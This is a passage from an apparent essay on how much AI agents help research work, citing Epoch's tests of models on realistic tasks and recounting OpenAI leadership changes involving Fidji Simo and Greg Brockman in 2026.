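This help is uneven. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch gave six leading models realistic tasks from its own work, the models did best on well-defined jobs such as coding and data analysis and fell short on jobs that needed broader judgement. Hong repeated the test in November with newer models, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. These results suggest that agents will help more with checking a circuit against its specification than with deciding what a speaker should do for a family. Agents also use accelerators that researchers want, although a few hundred agents need very little of a leading developer's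 capacity.

None of these remedies gives top executives much more time. *Фіджі Сімо залишає посаду №2 в OpenAI* (Сизов, 2026) recounts that hiring Simo in 2025 to run OpenAI's products and business operations let Altman concentrate on research, computing and safety. Simo gave up the job in July 2026 because of illness, and Altman had to look for a successor while OpenAI was considering a stock-market listing. By November, the staff building robots and other applied products reported to Greg Brockman, the company's president.
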